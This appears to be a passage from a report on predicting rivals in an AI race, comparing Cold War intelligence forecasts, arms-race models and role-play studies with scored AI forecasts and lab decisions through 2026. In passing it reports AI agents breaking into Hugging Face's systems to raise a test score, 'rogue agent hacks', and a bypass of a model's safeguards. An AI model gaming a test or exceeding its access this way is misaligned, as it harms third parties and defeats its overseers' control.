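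The exercise is less informative about China, because the scenario specifies China's decision and the participants all advise the American president. Nobody has to decide how China would respond to an American sprint. Intelligence Rising does have a Chinese team, but mostly Europeans and Americans have played it, and the facilitators doubt that players who portray a government confidently also portray it accurately. Their observation that the Chinese team took safety at least as seriously as the American team is therefore weak evidence about Chinese leaders.

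Such exercises can still expose gaps in a plan, because a single game may reveal a move the planner had overlooked. In Intelligence Rising, teams that had neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their work. A lab that intends to use a six-month lead for safety research can learn from one such game that theft could erase the lead, and it can improve its security without first estimating how likely theft is.

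## How well rivals were predicted in past arms races and conflicts

Historians can check forecasts from past arms races, but nobody can check whether real AI labs would behave like the players in a simulation. From the late 1940s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the armed services' intelligence branches put dates and numbers on their forecasts of Soviet weapons. Satellite photographs and other evidence later showed what the Soviet Union had built. Researchers have also checked forecasts of strikes, business disputes and political crises.

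### From the German bomb to the missile gap

During the Second World War, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and their fear helped start the American bomb project. They overestimated Germany, whose leaders decided in 1942 against an all-out effort and whose physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Allies found strong evidence of this only in late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos captured German papers in Strasbourg. The American project, by then well advanced, continued.

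American analysts then underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. It was more precise than the forecast from almost three years earlier, but less accurate. British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still late. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date even after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

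The analysts had reasoned that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore, that export controls kept it short of equipment, and that it would progress no faster than the United States had. But they had evidence against this. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts put more trust in pre-war geological surveys. Soviet scientists also knew for certain that a bomb would work, an advantage the Americans had lacked.

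Most of the later forecasts in the table come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could reach the United States from Soviet territory, while medium- and intermediate-range missiles threatened Europe and Asia.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | First atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low |
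| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| February 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range launchers | 709 by 1964 | Too low |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |

The forecast of 500 ICBMs, which followed the first Soviet test of such a missile and the launch of Sputnik in 1957, contributed to American fears of a "missile gap". Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes how US intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the gap. In an estimate approved in February 1960, most agencies expected 350 to 450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 640. The actual number was 91. Army and Navy analysts gave lower figures, but later in 1960 even they forecast about 50 for mid-1961, when the Soviets had four.

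Each service's forecasts could affect its share of the defence budget, and Bird and Bird note that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to gain most from a large Soviet threat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the error by boasting of mass production that did not exist. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly concluded that it had problems.

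Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had deployed fewer ICBMs than American agencies had forecast. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from that year concludes that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and to concentrate on a better design. The agencies had kept forecasting a build-up for about three years after Moscow rejected it.

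### The error changes sign

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. In work published from 1974, he collected the 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that he found US defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and early 1972. Most were ranges. The midpoint was too high in only two cases, and even the top of the range reached the true number in only nine.

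The ICBM forecasts also failed to improve. Those made between 1962 and 1969 fell short by an average of about 80 missile silos for each year they looked ahead, and the shortfall tended to grow. Wohlstetter used an invented example to explain why officials were slow to notice. A forecaster predicts 10 new launchers every year, and the rival always builds 100. In the first year, the forecast total is 10 against a real total of 100. In the tenth, it is 910 against 1,000, which looks 91% accurate because the forecast includes the 900 launchers already built, but the forecaster has still predicted only a tenth of the new ones. Wohlstetter also compared forecasts with real numbers for only the silos that the Soviets had not yet started at the time of the forecast, and the typical forecast was about a third of the real number.

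Embarrassment over the missile gap was probably part of the reason these forecasts were too low. In January 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reminded Congress that earlier forecasts of Soviet ICBMs had been too high, and asked it to bear this in mind when considering the new forecast for 1967. The midpoint of that forecast was about 120 silos too low. Analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds a similar mistake in the forecasts of medium-range missiles, where Americans treated Europe and Asia as secondary theatres, although the Soviet Union had hostile forces close to its borders.

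Wohlstetter's count refutes the claim that American forecasts were always too high, but it doesn't show that they were usually too low. He started in 1962, just after the missile gap, and his 51 forecasts largely repeated one mistaken assumption about Soviet aims. The error changed direction again in the 1970s, when, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. In any of these decades, a planner who corrected new forecasts for the last known error could have made them worse.

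Forecasts were much better for weapons already under construction. A Soviet ICBM silo took about a year and a half to finish, and a missile submarine's launchers about two and a half years. Wohlstetter found that American estimates of how many of these launchers would be ready by a given date were, at the midpoint, only 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarines. Analysts could count silos that were already being built, but to forecast further ahead than the construction time, they had to predict decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made.

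Decisions in a crisis were even harder to predict. In 1962 US intelligence agencies all agreed that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, shortly before American aircraft photographed missile sites there. Garthoff reports that the agencies also saw Soviet forces gather before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and near Poland in 1980 and 1981, when no invasion followed. They could not tell in any of these cases whether the troops would move.

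The rival's statements were also an unreliable guide. Khrushchev's claims about ICBMs were false, but his 1960 announcement that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million members was largely correct. The American estimate at the time was 4.3 million.

### Richardson's equations

Garthoff criticises the estimates for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when they depended partly on what the United States did. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had already put such reactions into equations between the world wars. In the simplest version, two identical states have arms levels x and y, which change at these rates:

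- Rate of change of x = ky − ax + g
- Rate of change of y = kx − ay + g

The number k measures how strongly each state reacts to its rival's arms, and the damping term a measures how strongly the cost of a state's own arms limits its arming. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

With n identical states, each reacts to n − 1 rivals. If all have the same level of arms, x, that level changes at the rate ((n − 1)k − a)x + g. Damping eventually stabilizes arms at g / (a − (n − 1)k) if (n − 1)k is below a, but arms grow without limit if it is above a. Unequal starting levels don't change this condition, because the gap between any two states shrinks at the rate a + k. The table uses a = 1, k = 0.4 and g = 1.

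| States | (n − 1)k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | Arms settle at 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Arms settle at 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Arms grow without limit, eventually doubling every 3.5 periods |
| 5 | 1.6 | Arms grow without limit, eventually doubling every 1.2 periods |

Adding a fourth state makes a stable race unstable, even though no state has become more aggressive. Near the threshold, small errors in estimating k also cause large errors in the forecast. With three states, arms settle at 5 if k is 0.4 and at 10 if k is 0.45, but they never settle if k is 0.5.

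Richardson fitted his model to the military spending of the two European alliances before the First World War and found a nearly perfect straight line. But the line had only four points, and many other explanations fit them equally well. In later tests, economists have found that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's military spending for part of their history, but have found little sign of this between Greece and Turkey. Such tests are difficult because two countries that raise their budgets for domestic reasons can look as if they are reacting to each other.

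The Cold War fits the simple model badly. Wohlstetter calculated that American spending on strategic nuclear forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, while Soviet strategic forces grew. Changing a, k or g along the way could explain the fall afterwards, but a forecaster would have needed to know those changes in advance.

The physicist Alvin Saperstein studied arms race models in which states do not react in simple proportion to each other's arms. He found that three-sided races became chaotic under a wider range of conditions than two-sided ones. Chaos would rule out long-range forecasts, as it does in the models of learning. His result is about equations, though, and annual arms budgets provide too few observations to show whether a real race was chaotic.

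### Two great powers or several

In a similar argument among political scientists about great powers, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two is more stable than a world with several, because each of the two knows where the main threat comes from and relies mostly on its own strength to meet it. When there are several, each must also guess who will side with whom and who will leave the fighting to others. Two powers can oppose each other in only one way, but five can divide into two camps in 15 ways. Waltz thought the typical danger was overreaction when there were two powers and miscalculation when there were several.

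Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that war becomes less likely as the number of powers grows. A state with four rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, which may be too little for a quarrel to escalate. States also have more chances to form ties that cut across their disputes. When one state arms, each of the others can assume that some of the new weapons are meant for someone else.

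In Richardson's equations, the effect of adding states to an arms race depends on how each state reacts to new rivals. If each reacts to every new rival as strongly as to the old ones, the race becomes unstable as states join. If each instead divides a fixed total reaction of 0.4 among its rivals, arms settle at 1.7 however many states there are. A planner who knows the number of rivals therefore also needs some evidence of how they divide their reactions to judge whether a race is stable.

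Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested both views on wars between 1820 and 1965. They noted that both sides largely agreed spreading power among more states increases uncertainty, but disagreed about whether uncertainty makes leaders reckless or cautious. They found that war was less common in the nineteenth century when power was more evenly spread, and in the twentieth when it was more concentrated. The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union seems to support Waltz, but it is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain it better than the number of powers does. Even if Deutsch and Singer were right that having more powers makes war less likely, it could still make rivals harder to predict.

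### Game theorists, students and experts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested which method best predicts decisions in conflicts, using six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Each participant read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts. Other people, mostly without special knowledge, made 207 forecasts using their unaided judgement. In another 158 groups, mostly of students, each person played someone in the dispute, and the group acted it out until it reached a decision or ran out of time. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

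| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board, over one of its drugs | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
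| Nurses and hospital managers, over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists did best in the drug dispute, where the board had no opponent to negotiate with. For the other five disputes, *Role Play Works* reports average accuracy of 28% for game theorists, 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play. A follow-up with eight conflicts, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), again found game theorists (31%) no better than students using unaided judgement (32%), while role-play reached 62%.

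Game theorists with more experience did not make better forecasts. Those with over ten years' experience were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for those with less than five. Many hardly seemed to use game theory. Five economics students rated how far each forecast applied it, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. But forecasts with higher ratings were not significantly more accurate, so using more theory might not have improved the forecasts.

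Green's preferred explanation is that role-play represents a conflict more realistically, because the players respond to each other's offers and refusals, whereas someone judging alone has to imagine the whole exchange. Experts can also forecast a conflict by listing similar past ones and considering how those ended. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who did this were right 45% of the time.

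A planner can also run several role-plays and take the most common result. In five of the six original disputes, more than half of the groups reached the real decision. But the forecast is useful only if planners believe it. Executives at a New Zealand electricity company acted out a new market, then ignored the result because it was so different from what they had expected. A manager later said that the exercise had predicted what happened, "to our cost".

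These tests cover only a few conflicts, and every list of options included the decision that was actually made. Planners have to think of the options themselves, as the surprise in Cuba showed. They also need an accurate description of the dispute and the people in it, which is harder to write when one side keeps its plans secret.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reports much greater success with a computer model. His model starts from experts' estimates of what each player wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. A simple version averages the positions, weighting each by influence times concern. Suppose a company's research chief wants a two-month pause and has a weight of 40, while its commercial chief wants none and has a weight of 60. The forecast is a pause of (40 × 2 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 0.8 months. The full model then simulates rounds of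 bargaining in which players put pressure on each other.

Bueno de Mesquita has often cited a CIA evaluation that found such forecasts right about 90% of the time. The same evaluation found that the agency's ordinary analysts were right about as often, though less precise, so many of the questions must have been fairly easy. Abbot Smith, who worked on the CIA's estimates, discusses this difficulty with scores in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, and admits that his own answer to questions about accuracy was usually "vague and unconvincing". Critics also object that outsiders could not inspect the full model or many of its forecasts. When political scientists compared several models on European Union decisions, the simple weighted average did at least as well as more elaborate models of bargaining. Much of the method's value may therefore come from asking experts about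 each player separately.

Experts do worse when they forecast without such structure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over almost two decades. On average, the specialists did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules such as projecting recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who relied on one big theory. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found people who forecast consistently well, but mostly on precise questions whose answers would be known within about a year.

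### What carries over to AI

In AI, too, work in progress is easier to predict than future decisions. A data centre takes many months to build, so an analyst who can see the construction site can forecast part of a lab's computing power, as American analysts forecast missile numbers from half-finished silos. A decision to pause a training run needs no construction, so an analyst who knows exactly how many chips a lab owns may still not foresee it, just as the agencies that watched Soviet divisions gather near Poland could not be sure whether they would invade.

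Forecasting Chinese progress from a shortage of advanced chips could repeat the mistake over uranium. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, but it found other sources and knew that a bomb could be built. DeepSeek likewise knew that reasoning models worked, because OpenAI's o1 had shown it. Chip controls may still have an effect, but forecasters should look for evidence of what the rival is actually producing, such as the calcium shipments in the Soviet case.

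Forecasters in the AI race have a stake in their estimates, as the Air Force did. A lab that wants public money or lighter regulation benefits from high estimates of Chinese capability, while a lab that wants its rivals to relax benefits from low estimates of its own capability. Cold War estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so planners can't correct for this bias by always lowering the estimates.

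Richardson's model applies less well to AI. Unlike missiles, AI models earn revenue, so a successful lab can afford to grow faster even if its rivals don't grow. The damping that keeps the model stable may therefore be weak in AI, or even reversed. Labs may also react mainly to the leading rival rather than to all of them, in which case a sixth lab would matter less than the formula for n states implies.

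AI forecasters can check their predictions sooner than Cold War forecasters, who waited years to learn how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Labs release models every few months, and anyone can see the results. A planner could have several groups role-play a rival's next public decision, such as whether to match a six-week training delay, and compare their answers with what the rival does. After a dozen such decisions, the planner would have more cases than Green had and could use them to judge whether role-play works on AI labs.

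## What has and has not been foreseen in the AI race since 2023

Many AI forecasts that named a date can now be checked. Most were about how capable AI would become, how much computing power it would use or how much money it would earn. The reviews that score these forecasts contain much less about what a particular lab would do next.

### Test scores and unsolved problems

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to predict AI progress, among other things. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many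 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than expected in all four cases. Better language models raised all four scores, so the errors are not independent. But the forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

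Across all 38 questions whose outcomes were known, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. This supports trend-following in AI less than it seems to, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

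The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a similar experiment between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI's results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated AI's results.

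The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. In April and May 2026 it asked about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

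In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own and other people's forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

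The largest errors concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve one as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Aigazine reports that the expert panel gave a 20% chance of AI solving one, or helping significantly, by 2030.

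Some forecasts were too high. Respondents to one survey expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 81%. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies also tended to be slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Checking AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that included many numbers it could check later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimate that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario places a year away takes about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

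The overall figure combines errors in both directions. The last row of the table comes from Todd.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading lab valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annual rate of revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

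A planner who slowed every forecast in the scenario to 65% of its original pace would have made the revenue forecasts worse.

Even for time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the project's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve in its original graph, which contained a mistake. Computing power grew mostly as forecast, except possibly for the size of the largest single training run, which Lifland and Kokotajlo could not establish with any confidence.

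### Trends that changed speed

Extending a trend works only while its speed stays the same. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* recounts that, as of March 2025, METR's time horizons had been doubling every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the faster trend has held.

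In March 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about one hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

Hardware growth slowed over the same period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anyone who had extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected a 36-fold increase, but the later rate gives about a sixfold increase. Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that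 the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. A forecaster who watched only chip sales would have expected AI progress to slow when it was speeding up.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of large gains to come.

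Forecasts of AI research itself have moved in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance of early automation because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A 2026 Redwood article shortened the forecast again after several new models in a row beat expectations. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* likewise moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

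A larger change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. The speed-up put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that had predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred.

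METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the speed-up would be much less surprising. A doubling at one company also doesn't show whether older forecasts of a bigger change were right. In METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration and the median superforecaster 18%, even assuming that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long projects.

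### DeepSeek, release dates and the lead

Showing that people failed to foresee a rival's move requires a probability recorded beforehand, not just headlines about a shock. None of the exercises described so far produced one for DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, because the tournament took place before DeepSeek existed, and the expert panel and *AI 2027* came after R1.

DeepSeek had given a public clue, though, by releasing a preview of R1 in November 2024 and announcing that the full model would follow. Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January, a week after R1 came out, which suggests that investors had changed their minds about what the model meant for chip sales. The fall does not show that they had thought the release unlikely, although people often cite it as proof of surprise.

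Release dates in 2026 depended on officials as well as on labs. According to *AI #173*, the White House used export controls that summer to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were unavailable for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought its capabilities were similar. Even a competitor who knew Anthropic's schedule would not have predicted the shutdown. The GPT-5.6 delay was easier to anticipate because the shutdown had shown how officials might treat such a model.

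Forecasting sites include questions about single companies. Metaculus, for example, took forecasts on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute, Lifland and Kokotajlo, and Todd mainly score forecasts of test results, computing power and money, so their reviews show little about how well anyone predicts a rival's release dates.

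The forecasts also give little indication of who will lead. *AI 2027* gives the lead to an invented company, OpenBrain. The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion in revenue was a combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could be right whichever of the two was larger. In October 2025 OpenAI was worth $500 billion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing suggested a value of more than $2 trillion. Market value is only a rough sign of who has the best model. Without odds from 2025 on which of the two companies would be ahead, nobody can tell how far Anthropic's rise was foreseen.

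### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, at 10 a.m. in Washington, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of xAI wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

Berkowitz calls these hours "startling" but cites no forecast or betting odds from before that day. Martin notes that AI stocks fell the following week, which is slight evidence that investors had not fully expected the news. But Altman had also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so the fall does not show how unlikely the endorsements had seemed.

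Anyone following the labs closely had reason to expect something like this. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score on a test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei himself, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer were among the signatories of that month's employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone else paused.

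Musk was harder to predict. He had signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for a six-month pause, but he had stayed out of the recent calls for a slowdown. A forecaster could have expected either support or silence from him, depending on whether they relied on his older statements or his latest conduct.

Amodei's position changed during 2026. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes him arguing earlier in the year that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", but in September he wanted limits on the speed of progress. He says he changed his position because, that summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. A rival could not have predicted his essay months ahead without predicting the breach.

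### Who acted and who only spoke

The endorsements differed in how much they promised. In their messages, Musk and Hassabis named no step their companies would take. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

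David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted rules that favoured themselves. Trump also pushed back against a slowdown. On 29 September he gathered the companies to sign the voluntary accord, a single page that he called "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day OpenAI launched a range of products meant to let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant.

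Chinese commentators also doubted the labs' motives. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who thought the leading American labs wanted to turn a short lead into lasting barriers for others. As evidence, the article lists Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including one worth $45 billion and another worth more than $100 billion over ten years. Such contracts gave a rival little reason to expect a pause, though they do not prove that a lab will develop at full speed, since it also needs chips to serve customers and do safety research.

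A hostile reading of Amodei's essay was likely, because it also called for the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. Asked about the essay two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition". But the commentary was a poor guide to what the two governments would do. That same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

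The clearest action came on 30 November, eleven weeks after the essay, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Of the four companies whose leaders had spoken on 12 September, only Anthropic appears to have announced such a delay since.

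In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. If that research loses only a few days, Anthropic also loses less than six weeks of its lead, and rivals have less reason to treat the delay as a sacrifice.

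Anthropic's second promise, which may matter more, is that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so it is not an independent check. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that he should have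 written 85 instead of 50.

### What outsiders could not see

Competitors learned of these pauses late. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents it had reported in late July, but disclosed the pause only around the start of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It announced the later delay on the last day of the month in which training should have begun. Neither pause withdrew a product from sale, so a rival watching only released models would have missed both. In *Racing to Ruin*, endless racing becomes an equilibrium when news travels slowly enough.

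Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have also typically been too high, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power had.

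Overestimating the compute used to train one lab's model can spoil forecasts about other labs. Suppose analysts believe that a leading model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it really took 10²⁶. They will conclude that a Chinese lab limited to 10²⁶ has only a third of the compute it needs to match that model, when it has enough and lacks only the methods, which may leak. The analysts will therefore expect too much from chip controls. Lifland and Kokotajlo were more careful. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no lab had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but they said that the secrecy around training made a larger one hard to rule out.

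The models a lab uses internally, which are the ones that speed up its research, can be well ahead of those it sells. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace a lab's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless labs deliberately slowed down. They name the report as the largest single reason for the change, ahead of any of the public results they had been following.

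### The kind of prediction with the best record

Forecasts of the overall pace have the best record of the four kinds, partly because so few people have tracked the accuracy of the others. The record is still poor, but most of the errors were underestimates. Task length and revenue, for example, had roughly reached the median superforecaster's end-of-2026 figures by the middle of that year. A planner can allow for this by having safeguards ready earlier than the median forecast suggests.

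Rivals' next moves have been easier to predict in outline than in detail. By August 2026 a careful reader could have guessed that most of the leading labs would support a slowdown, but could not have guessed that they would all do so on the same Saturday, or which of them would then delay a training run. Predictions of who will lead have no comparable scores, so their accuracy is unknown.

The evidence on reactions is the weakest. Three rival leaders agreed with Amodei within nine hours of his essay, but all four had watched the same breach that summer, and Altman had talked of pacing in July. Nobody can tell how many of the three would have called for a slowdown if Amodei had published nothing.

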